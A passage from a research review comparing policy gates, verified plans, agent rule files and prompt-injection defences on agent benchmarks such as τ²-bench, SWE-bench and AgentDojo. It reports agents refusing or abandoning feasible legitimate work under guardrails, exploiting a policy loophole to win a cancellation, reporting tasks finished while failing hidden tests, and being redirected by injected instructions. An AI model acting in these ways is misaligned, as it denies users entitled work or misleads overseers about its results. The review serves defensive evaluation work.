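A serious objection to the positive results is that the researchers build their gates from the same policy that determines which final database τ²-bench accepts. A correct gate therefore rules out some of the wrong answers in advance. On this view, the experiments show only that enforcing a policy improves scores on a test of obeying it.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) divides τ²-bench's tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must make the right change. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the correct outcome in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to change nothing, so an agent that never changed anything could score up to 48% on them.

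Llama-3.3-70B came close to being such an agent. Without a gate, it made 413 changes in 250 runs, and Yu and colleagues' checker counted 359 of them as violations. With the gate, it made 28 changes and passed 46.8% of runs. Removing its tools for making changes might have worked about as well as the gate. The gated scores of gpt-4o-mini (42.0%) and gemma-4-26B (47.6%) are also below 48%, although gemma still made a change in about half of its runs. For these agents, a higher score is poor evidence that they served customers who were entitled to something any better.

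The stronger agents' results are harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.2 could reach 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 could reach 86.0% only by making many correct changes. Their additional successes could still have come mostly from better refusals, and the published results don't separate successes from refusals and successes from correct changes.

The objection also doesn't make the gain artificial, because a gate uses only the policy and the current records, which a real airline has, and has no access to the task's answer. The agents had the same policy in their prompts and broke it anyway. A real airline would also count a wrongly cancelled ticket as a failure. The gain shows that a model can have a rule in its prompt and still fail tasks by breaking it, and that an agent can often still reach the right outcome after a block. It doesn't show that a gate makes an agent better at parts of the job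 that the rules don't cover.

A fairer test of capability counts only tasks that require a change, because a gate can't help on those by making the agent passive. Based on the results Zhang and colleagues report, Qwen3.6-35B succeeded on 54% of these 26 tasks without the gate and 62% with it. The gate blocked only 12 calls in the whole experiment, so most of that difference must be chance, but there is no sign that it interfered with legitimate changes. When they replayed the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions, the gate allowed all of them.

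## Experiments that offer a permitted alternative after a block

Most gates and verifiers reject a call, give a reason and leave the agent to work out what to do next. Agents often fail at that point. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, only 6% to 26% of blocked runs went on to succeed. If enforcement lowers task success because agents rarely recover from a block, the loss should be smaller when the system helps the agent continue with a better explanation, another attempt at the call, or a plan that software has checked in advance.

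### Explained and unexplained refusals

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with and without a reason. It tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on the 278 tasks of τ²-bench under three conditions. The first had no gate. In the second, the gate reported only that the call had not run. In the third, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

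| Five models together | No gate | Bare refusal | Explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

Explaining a refusal made agents less likely to repeat the blocked call and more likely to fix it, but the effect on task completion was small. Bare refusals lowered completion by 3.8 points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Explained refusals lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21), as could the 2-point difference between the two kinds of refusal (p = 0.13).

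The gate also had few forbidden changes to prevent in this experiment. Agents without it made at least 33, in 28 of 1,390 runs. Across the two gated conditions, the gate blocked 1,702 calls, 164 of which broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's policy.

Sankar and colleagues also tested whether software could work out the permitted call by itself. Wrong argument values caused 252 of the 1,613 policy refusals. For 88 of these, a program found a similar call that the rules allowed, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The program ran only after the experiment, so no agent received a correction. Editing the call couldn't fix most of the other refusals, because the agent needed to complete an earlier step, get the customer's approval or make no call at all.

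A false block does much more damage when the agent can't get the call approved later. *TACT-Bench* (2026) describes a gate that blocked 322 authorised calls in 1,242 conversations with honest customers. It later allowed 175 of them, after the agent completed a missing step such as getting explicit confirmation. The other 147 never went through, and 100 of the 101 conversations containing them failed. Some of those would have failed anyway, since the gate raised total failures by only 83.

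Agents may also give up when they could continue. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers found that a guardrail for coding agents made 129 runs safer, but that 55 runs lost legitimate work that was still feasible. Guidance can even encourage agents to give up. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which tests recovery from tool faults rather than policy blocks, agents did worse with a detailed message than with a neutral one. The detailed message told them to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. The agents that did worse stopped calling tools, although six tools were still available.

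### Resampling until a call complies

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden tool call before it runs. The paper's main example uses τ-bench's retail policy, which requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. A customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy, looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer.

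In Agent-C, a developer writes the rule in a small logic language. It amounts to this:

- If step t is `get_order_details(o)`, then at some earlier step t′ < t, `find_user_id_by_email` returned a customer u, and u owns order o.

The policy also accepts a name and postcode as identification, so a complete rule has to allow that route too. Otherwise it would block agents that had identified the customer correctly. The system enforces the rules as follows:

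1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, under constrained decoding that keeps the call in the right format.
2. Before the call runs, the software adds it to a record of all previous calls. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks whether any continuation of that record could satisfy the rules.
3. If one could, the call runs. If not, the software deletes the call and the model writes another, with a penalty on repeating the first.
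4. If the model runs out of attempts, it gets an error message with possible reasons and continues from there.

In the camera example, the agent then identifies the customer before opening the order. Agent-C needs access to token probabilities to delete part of a response, and companies don't fully provide these for closed models. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again.

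Conformance, the share of runs in which no rule is broken, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility, as Kamath and colleagues define it, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Their utility measure counts only successes that comply with the rules, so these figures don't show whether task success regardless of compliance rose or fell.

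The conformance averages include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer tries to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. On the 165 ordinary tasks, both models already complied in about 86% of runs. The utility averages are also higher than the results for each domain imply. Weighted by number of tasks, the domain results rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The gain is 3 to 5 points with either set of averages.

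The formula b × (r − s) can be used to roughly estimate the recovery rate, r. A run that breaks a rule scores zero for compliant success, so s is zero when the block is correct. If b is the share of unguarded runs that broke a rule, then r is the gain in compliant success divided by b.

| Ordinary tasks | Unguarded runs that broke a rule | Compliant success, unguarded → Agent-C | Implied recovery |
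|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5, retail | 8.1% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 62.3% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 28.7% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 64.7% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 29% |

These estimates assume that Agent-C didn't change the other runs, and the smaller gains are uncertain. Still, recovery looks better in retail for all three models, probably because in many retail violations the agent looked something up before identifying the customer, which it can fix by asking for an email address. There is no such easy fix when a customer's ticket doesn't qualify for cancellation.

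The airline gains are also weaker evidence of useful work, because an agent that quits immediately scores 38% on these original τ-bench tasks. With Agent-C, the three Qwen3 models scored between 35% and 39%, and the smallest, Qwen3-8B, did best. Their retail gains are more convincing, because quitting scores only 6% there. Qwen3-8B went from 11.3% to 42.1% on the retail tasks.

Most of that gain remained without the fine-grained resampling. When Kamath and colleagues simply prompted the model again from the start, Qwen3-8B still reached 36.5% in retail, but it wrote about 67% more tokens per response than with partial deletion. Qwen3-32B also took 44% longer per ordinary task with the full Agent-C system than without it.

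### Checking a plan before the first call

Agent-C can establish that the rules could still hold after a call, but not that the agent could still finish the task. It might therefore let the agent book a $400 outbound flight that leaves too little money for the return. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model write a plan before it calls any tool.

The plan is a flowchart in a simple programming language. For a request to cancel a reservation, a first draft might look up the booking, cancel it if it is under 24 hours old and refuse otherwise. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules, that each tool gets valid inputs and that the plan can't get stuck. Dafny rejects this draft because it lacks a required check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The model gets a description of the error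 and can revise the plan up to eight times. To keep plans short, the model can insert ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds.

The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, which shrinks as results come in. It may depart from the plan, so a gate also checks every call. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the gate blocks the call and identifies the missing check, and the plan shows the permitted next steps. If the model never produces a fully verified plan, the agent continues with the best one it has, plus warnings about the rules still unproved.

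He and colleagues compared Soteria with three ordinary guardrails. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails had the same language model judge each call against the policy. AgentSpec checked calls against rules the researchers translated from Soteria's. Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC) checked preconditions and other requirements while the agent ran. The tests used τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and the command line.

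| Claude Opus 4.6, raw → compliant success (%) | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 64.0 → 52.0 | 53.5 → 46.5 | 30.2 → 11.6 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 70.0 → 54.0 | 43.0 → 38.6 | 20.9 → 9.3 |
| AgentSpec | 62.0 → 56.0 | 44.7 → 37.7 | 27.9 → 9.3 |
| ABC | 56.0 → 50.0 | 35.1 → 29.8 | 20.9 → 4.7 |
| Soteria | 88.0 → 88.0 | 90.4 → 90.4 | 18.6 → 18.6 |

#### The ordinary guardrails

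On retail tasks, all three ordinary guardrails lowered Opus's score, even when only compliant successes counted. On airline tasks, NeMo and AgentSpec raised its compliant success slightly. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar difference between the domains, but all three guardrails lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's compliant success in both. Across the four models, ordinary guardrails raised compliant success in 7 of 12 airline comparisons but only 1 of 12 in retail.

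Each comparison is a single run, so some of these differences are noise, but the losses in retail are consistent and so less likely to be. Opus broke a rule in only 12% of its unguarded retail runs, which left little room for improvement, and the guardrails only reduced the number of violations from 17 to between 13 and 16. AgentSpec can help in retail too when the model breaks rules more often. In the Agent-C experiments, it raised Qwen3-32B's compliant success from 25.5% to 37.4%, while DynaGuard lowered it to 9.6%.

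#### Soteria's gain in retail

Soteria's largest improvement was on retail tasks, where Opus's compliant success rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Preventing violations can explain only a small part of this gain, because raw success also rose by 37 points. The unguarded agent often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. It did this explicitly in 23 tasks. In one, it made eleven lookups for an exchange and then gave up, while the same model with a plan completed it.

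But the unguarded score is surprisingly low. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, a leaderboard, lists Opus 4.6 at 91.9%. He and colleagues ran the model at low reasoning effort, although the default is high according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and they had the same model play the customer. These choices may account for much of the gap. Soteria seems to have brought an agent weakened by its setup back to roughly the level it reaches under better conditions, so the result is weak evidence that verified plans would help an agent that already performs well. It does show that an agent can succeed at a high rate under strict enforcement when most tasks require changing the database.

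#### The loss on Toolathlon

On Toolathlon, Soteria lowered the number of tasks Opus completed from 13 (30.2%) to 8 (18.6%), but raised the number it completed without breaking a rule from 5 (11.6%) to 8 (18.6%).

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. One rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. A gate can't enforce this by blocking the write, because the read comes afterwards, so Soteria puts the read in the plan and checks at the end that it happened. A company that only wants a correct file would probably prefer 13 completed tasks to 8.

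### Separating planning from blocking

He and colleagues added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks, using two of the smaller models. The first row below comes from their main comparison.

| Airline, raw → compliant success (%) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan or gate | 48 → 34 | 52 → 28 |
| Plan | 54 → 44 | 58 → 32 |
| Plan with verification | 56 → 46 | 56 → 32 |
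| Sub-plans added | 54 → 50 | 62 → 38 |
| Gate added | 60 → 60 | 62 → 62 |

Writing a plan raised raw success by 6 points for both models. Verifying the plan changed raw or compliant success by at most one task. The gate produced the largest gains in compliant success, 10 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 24 for Gemini, without lowering raw success.

Before the gate was in place, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of runs and Gemini in 42%. Applying the calculation used for Agent-C to these rates gives recovery rates of about 50% and 57%, higher than any of Agent-C's airline figures in the table. This fits the idea that a plan helps an agent recover, but many of the violations were skipped checks, which an agent can fix by calling the tool named in the error message.

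The experiment didn't test the same gate without a plan, which would have been the most useful comparison. The closest substitute is AgentSpec, which used a translation of the same rules but let some violations through. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, average compliant success was 35.2% without a guardrail, 48.0% with AgentSpec and 50.8% with Soteria, which had three planning retries instead of eight. The confidence intervals for AgentSpec and Soteria overlap. For this model, AgentSpec, an ordinary rule checker, achieved about four fifths of Soteria's gain. Its 12.8-point gain is close to the 12.4 points that gpt-4o-mini gained from Vikas Reddy and colleagues' simple airline gates.

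### What 100% conformance covers

Both systems reach 100% conformance partly by definition, because the researchers measure violations with the same rules that the software enforces. The figure confirms that the enforcement works, but not that the rules are correct or complete.

He and colleagues spent a few hours on each benchmark, producing 24 rules for airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model drafted the rules and the researchers checked them clause by clause. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules and added missing ones, which shows that the initial check was not enough. Revising rules this way is sensible for a company, but in an experiment it risks fitting them to the test tasks.

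The published rules still have gaps. The airline's policy lets a passenger cancel because of insurance only if the insurance covers the reason, but Soteria's cancellation rule accepts any insured passenger. The retail policy requires the customer to confirm a change, but none of Soteria's retail rules enforces this, because the rules can refer only to tool calls and not to the conversation. Agent-C solves this problem by adding a tool that records the customer's approval.

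In another case, the violation was mainly procedural. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it, earning full marks on the benchmark. He et al. regard the upgrade as an unintended workaround, but their published rules would only have forced the agent to check, before cancelling, whether any flights had been flown. Anthropic had reported policy loopholes in these airline tasks, and they were still unfixed when it tested Opus 4.6.

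Wrong rules of this kind don't directly inflate compliant success, because the final database must also be correct. But rules about procedure can lower it. If an agent reads the flight dates itself and rightly cancels a reservation without calling the tool that checks for flown flights, it breaks Soteria's rule, and the run doesn't count as a compliant success. Some of the difference between the unguarded agents' raw and compliant success therefore comes from skipped steps in otherwise correct work.

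Language models may reduce the effort of writing rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language. Qwen3-8B had the same compliant success rate, 42.1%, with these rules as with the handwritten ones, even though the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. The test covered one model and one short policy, and it couldn't show whether both sets of rules had the same omissions.

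## Experiments on written rules in an agent's instructions

Agent-C and Soteria need software that checks every tool call. A simpler option is to give the agent written rules and rely on it to follow them. Coding agents read such rules at the start of each session from a text file in the project folder, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, calls these files "context, not enforced configuration". For rules that must be enforced, Anthropic recommends a hook, a program that can block an action regardless of the model's output.

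An agent can break a written rule. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 60 coding jobs with 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed 72% to 86% of the rules that applied, but only 66% to 79% of those that went against their usual behavior. Another language model did most of the grading, so the exact rates are uncertain. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares a written limit with an enforced one. Agents with a written limit of 30 iterations often exceeded it, once reaching 67. In a similar system whose software enforced the limit, no agent exceeded it.

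A written rule also takes up the model's attention, because the model reads the rule file in every session. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly found that a new rule helps less as instructions fill more of the text a model can handle. Written rules can therefore spoil runs in which the agent would have broken none of them, which the formula b × (r − s) doesn't allow for. Let p be the success rate without rules, h the chance that the rules turn a failure into a success, and d the chance that they turn a success into a failure. Then:

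- change in success = (1 − p) × h − p × d

If h were 20% and d were 2%, an agent that succeeds half the time would gain 9 points, while an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would lose about 1.

### Random rules and expert rules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on rule files, reported in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They collected 679 files containing 25,532 usable rules from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 over 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, graded by running each project's tests. To save money, they first had the agent attempt every task three times without rules and kept the 58 tasks it solved once or twice.

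| Rules given, 58 tasks | Success (%) | Failures fixed | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | – | – |
| Three random files from GitHub | 63.8 | 12 | 4 |
| Expert-written | 63.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Most popular on GitHub | 60.3 | 18 | 12 |
| For a different kind of programming | 58.6 | 15 | 10 |
| For the same kind of programming | 56.9 | 11 | 7 |
| Popular rules, sentences shuffled | 56.9 | 13 | 9 |
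| Files already in Claude's format | 56.9 | 15 | 11 |

The 13.8-point gain amounts to eight tasks, and the selection of tasks makes it much larger than it would be on the whole benchmark. The agent had solved the other 442 tasks either every time or never. If rules made no difference to those, the gain on all 500 would be 1.6 points.

Choosing borderline tasks doesn't by itself favour the rules, because the agent without rules attempted the 58 tasks again for this comparison. But it did so only once, and its score of 50.0% looks like bad luck, since the same agent scored 60.3% on the same tasks without rules in the next experiment. Compared with that second score, the agent solved two more tasks with the random or expert rules, the same number with the popular rules and fewer with the other four sets. Xing Zhang and colleagues base their claim that rules help on all seven sets beating the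 50.0% baseline, which they calculate would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the seven comparisons are independent, but they all use the same baseline run.

They attribute the results to "context priming", the idea that any structured, relevant text makes the model work more carefully, whatever the rules are. They didn't test this against a minimal prompt, such as a single sentence asking the agent to follow best practices. Their random files were also real coding advice, not meaningless text.

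Their later results count against priming. On 35 of the borderline tasks, success averaged 72.0% over five runs without rules, 67.2% over ten runs with a single rule, and 64.6% over five runs with two. With 18 expert rules it was 65.7%. These differences may be noise, but priming predicts higher success with rules than without. Random and expert rules may have done equally well because neither had much effect. Adding more rules also did little harm, since average success stayed between 59% and 67% with 0 to 50 rules.

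#### Prohibitions and instructions

Xing Zhang and colleagues removed the 18 expert rules one at a time. Removing any one of three rules, all of them prohibitions, lowered success by more than 5 points. Success rose by more than 5 points when they removed any one of four others, all of which told the agent to do something, such as "follow the existing code style". Removing the rule against refactoring (reorganising) unrelated code had the largest effect and lowered success by 20 points.

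Error pruning could explain this pattern, since a prohibition removes a way to fail while an instruction adds work. But the evidence is weak. With 35 tasks, a 5-point difference is fewer than two tasks, and two other prohibitions had almost no effect. Only the refactoring result was statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after correcting for 18 comparisons.

Other results from the same study don't fit the pattern. The ban on installing new dependencies, one of the three helpful prohibitions, was among the most harmful rules when the agent was given one rule at a time. With only that rule, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it normally solves, compared with 2 on a rerun without rules. In another test, the agent scored 60.3% with ten safety rules, all prohibitions, and 63.8% with ten rules about tools and working procedures. SWE-bench also rewards small, targeted changes, so a rule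 against refactoring may help less on other kinds of work.

### Rule files in real projects

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written a rule file. Rule files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three changes could be due to chance. The generated files clearly raised costs, by 20% and 23%, while the developers' files raised costs by up to 19%.

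The rules in the files changed how the agents worked but didn't make them succeed more often. The agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 spent 14% to 22% more tokens on reasoning with the generated files.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found that context files had no clear effect on success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5. With only 17 tasks, the experiment could have missed even a 30-point effect. But Khatri's reading of the near misses suggests that the agents failed because they made mistakes in difficult code, not because they lacked a fact that the file could have supplied. Files may still save time. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, and Claude finished about 23% sooner with that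 warning, though on only five tasks.

A rule can matter much more when the agent can't infer what the developer wants. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), the correct solution had to depart from a convention used throughout the existing code. Agents produced a correct solution in 0 of 60 trials without guidance and in 59 of 60 with a written rule. The rule's content was clearly essential here, which limits how far the priming explanation could apply.

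#### Following a rule too strictly

Following a rule sometimes makes an agent do worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested four coding agents on sets of 12 or 20 small projects, with and without a 278-word rule file. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The pass rates of the other three, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5, changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

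One rule required certain requests, such as payments, to include a unique key so that the software wouldn't process them twice. Another required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex required the key even in functions whose tasks didn't mention it, and the hidden tests, which never sent a key, failed. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex passed its own tests and reported that it had finished, but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

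Dhuri hadn't intended the two rules to conflict, and accepts that Codex's reading is defensible. Tests written for that reading would probably have penalised the other three agents instead. Codex passed every test when given a neutral file of about the same length, so the amount of text wasn't the problem.

Outdated rules cause similar trouble. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex rewrote working code to match an old AGENTS.md in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those. Claude Code never did this. Adding one sentence that made the agents follow the existing code stopped all the rewrites.

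### Light, balanced and strict instructions

*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested six models with three levels of instruction. The light version stated a role and the task in two lines. The balanced version added four working steps and a list of files the model could change. The strict version had six stages, the same kind of list, success criteria and a description of how to check the work. All three versions were text, and nothing enforced them.

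| Tasks completed (%) | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 4, 2B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 16.7 | 4.2 | 20.8 |

Each figure comes from a single run of 24 tasks, so one task is worth 4.2 percentage points. Gemini's drop from 23 completed tasks to 14 is unlikely to be due to chance, and so are the small Qwen model's swings between 0, 14 and 1. But Qwen3.5-122B completed only one more task with strict instructions than with light ones. Cho suggests that chat models do best with light instructions and reasoning models with strict ones, but this explanation was proposed after the results were in and is based on one model of each type.

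Gemini could still do the tasks. All 18 of its failures under the longer instructions were format violations, probably because it wrote explanations where the grader accepted only JSON. It completed every task in the two categories that tested editing and repairing files. As in the JSON experiments, a more forgiving grader might have recorded a much smaller loss.

The small Qwen model's failures are harder to explain. With light instructions, it changed the wrong file in 15 tasks. The balanced version's list of permitted files could have helped to prevent this, but the strict version also had a list, and the model made the same mistake in 15 tasks there too. It could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, and every prompt contained all twelve project files, so the longest instructions may have left too little room. The small Gemma model, however, had the same limit and did equally well in all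 three conditions.

The models in this experiment had no tools for exploring the project, so their task was more like answering single questions than doing an agent's usual work.

### Rules derived from past failures

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang turned 461 recorded failures by an agent into 15 guardrails, each with a condition, a prohibition, any exceptions and a safe alternative. For example, if a test exposes a bug in the program, the agent must not change the test to make it pass unless the task calls for that. Instead, it should fix the program and run the test again. The agent loads only the rules that concern its current work, and the average cost per run rose by 2.5%.

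Dai and Wang tested the guardrails on 100 new tasks, three times each, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Every task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| 300 runs each | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
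| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |

A run counted as successful only if it contained no abnormal behaviour, so this measure resembles compliant success. The 13.3-point gain is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 5 to 22 points), but it came from better behaviour rather than more completed legitimate work. Completed work fell by 7 points, which could be noise, but unnecessary refusals clearly increased.

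The planted problems also favour the guardrails, because the rules came from failures on the same kind of task. In ordinary jobs, the rules would have fewer mistakes to prevent, but the agent might still refuse too much. The reviewers could see which runs had guardrails, and this may have influenced their judgements.

### Do stronger models need fewer rules?

Rules that help an agent do its job are less useful to a stronger model, because it already succeeds more often. That leaves fewer failures for the rules to correct and more successes that they could spoil. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a set of reasoning rules gave GPT-4o a 4-point advantage, but GPT-5 solved 97 of 100 problems with or without them, so the rules could have fixed at most three failures.

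Comparisons of whole harnesses also suggest that added structure improves performance less for stronger models, although these comparisons change much more than the written rules. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a feature-rich harness beat a minimal one by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a planning component raised success for weaker models, but for stronger ones it mainly cut costs and slightly lowered success.

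The trend isn't smooth, however. *Beyond the Model* suggests that very weak models can't use a complex harness, which fits Llama 3.2's low scores at every level of instruction. Among capable models, differences in behavior can matter more than differences in capability. For example, the same rule file lowered Codex's score by a third but barely affected Claude Code's.

Very capable models also need rules about what a developer wants, since they can't always infer that from the code. They don't always follow those rules, however. Claude Opus 4.7, the most compliant model that Huang and colleagues tested, broke 21% of the rules that went against its default behavior. In the airline experiments, gates helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 even when the policy was in their instructions, but they did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro.

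## Experiments on permissions and prompt-injection defences

The gates, plans and rule files described so far mostly protect a company from its agent's own mistakes. An agent can also be misled by something it reads. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent opens, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. An agent that opens a bill to pay it might then send money to someone else. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the file's contents as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of who wrote which part.

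Some defences filter what the agent reads, and others restrict what it can do afterwards. Both can interfere with legitimate tasks, so researchers have to test them with and without an attack.

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. In one task, the user asks the agent to add a new colleague, Dora, to Slack using the email address on her website. There are also 35 goals that an outsider might pursue, and pairing these with the tasks gives 949 attacked runs. A program checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the outsider wanted. An agent that does both can still get credit for the task, so success under attack is a form of raw success.

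### The same defence with and without an attack

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with three runs of each. The simplest repeats the user's request after the tool results. Spotlighting puts special characters around tool results to mark them as outside text. The sanitizer uses an extra language model call to rewrite each tool result to remove any instructions unrelated to the request. The detector is a small classifier trained to recognise injected text.

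| GPT-4o on AgentDojo (%) | Success, no attack | Success under attack | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0 | 60.9 | 34.2 |
| Request repeated | 81.5 | 69.9 | 23.7 |
| Spotlighting | 74.0 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Sanitizer | 67.7 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| Detector | 40.5 | 32.0 | 14.0 |

Three of the four defences raised or lowered success depending on whether the agent was under attack. The sanitizer lowered success by 15 points without an attack and raised it by 7 points with one. Repeating the request lowered it by 1.5 points without an attack, which is well within the noise, and raised it by 9 points with one. Attacks lowered the undefended agent's success by 22 points, so a defence could recover some of that loss. Without an attack there was no such loss to recover, so any effect on the agent's work was likely to be harmful.

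If q is the share of runs that contain an attack, then:

- change in success = (1 − q) × (change without an attack) + q × (change under attack)

With these figures, repeating the request increases the number of completed tasks once about 14% of runs contain an attack. The sanitizer does so only above 68%, and few agents can be under attack that often. But a company that also cares about stolen money or leaked data might well prefer the sanitizer, which stopped nearly every attack in this test, while repetition let through more than two thirds of the attacks that had succeeded without it.

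The detector lowered success in both conditions. It did even worse on τ-bench, where GPT-4o's success without attacks fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. Judging by the scores, these appear to be the 115 retail tasks, on which an agent that quits immediately gets 6%.

Flaws in the benchmark caused part of the gain under attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the injected text sometimes replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. Some checks were also too strict. One failed an agent that sent the right message if it also sent any other. After the researchers fixed these problems, the undefended agent scored 72.2% under attack. Repeating the request still raised the score to 79.9%, but the sanitizer raised it only to 72.6%. Without an attack, the sanitizer still lowered the score by about 15 points.

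They attribute most of that loss to the agent. In nine tasks, success fell in at least two of the three runs, and they judged that the sanitizer had removed necessary information in only two of those tasks. In the other seven, the information was still there and the agent made a mistake. But mistakes unrelated to the sanitizer should have been about as common without it, so the sanitizer's rewriting probably made some tool results harder to use.

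#### Detectors and reminders on newer models

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with five models on AgentDojo's 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks. A reminder of the user's request again had almost no effect on clean success, changing it by between −1.8 and +3.5 points (one to two tasks). Among the detectors, ProtectAI, the one used in the GPT-4o experiment, lowered clean success by 19 to 42 points, and PIGuard by 23 to 44. PromptGuard did little harm but stopped few attacks.

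These losses come from false blocks, and their size depends on the kind of text an agent reads. With PIGuard, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed all 16 banking tasks, one more than without it, but its score on the travel tasks fell from 80% to 5%. Testing the detector only on banking tasks would have missed this loss.

Defences also have less room to raise task success in newer models. Without any defence, the benchmark's standard attacks worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of runs, so even a perfect filter could add very little. That low rate doesn't mean the model is safe, since Ma and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defence often worked much better than the standard ones.

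### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. Its designers treat everything a tool returns as possibly hostile and prevent it from choosing the agent's actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the system in detail. For the request to add Dora to Slack, it would work like this:

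1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no tool results. It writes a short Python program that fetches Dora's web page, finds the email address and invites her.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the web page as a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. To find the address, the program hands the page to a second model, which can read untrusted text but can't call any tools.
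4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against security policies, such as a ban on emailing private data to people who aren't allowed to see it.

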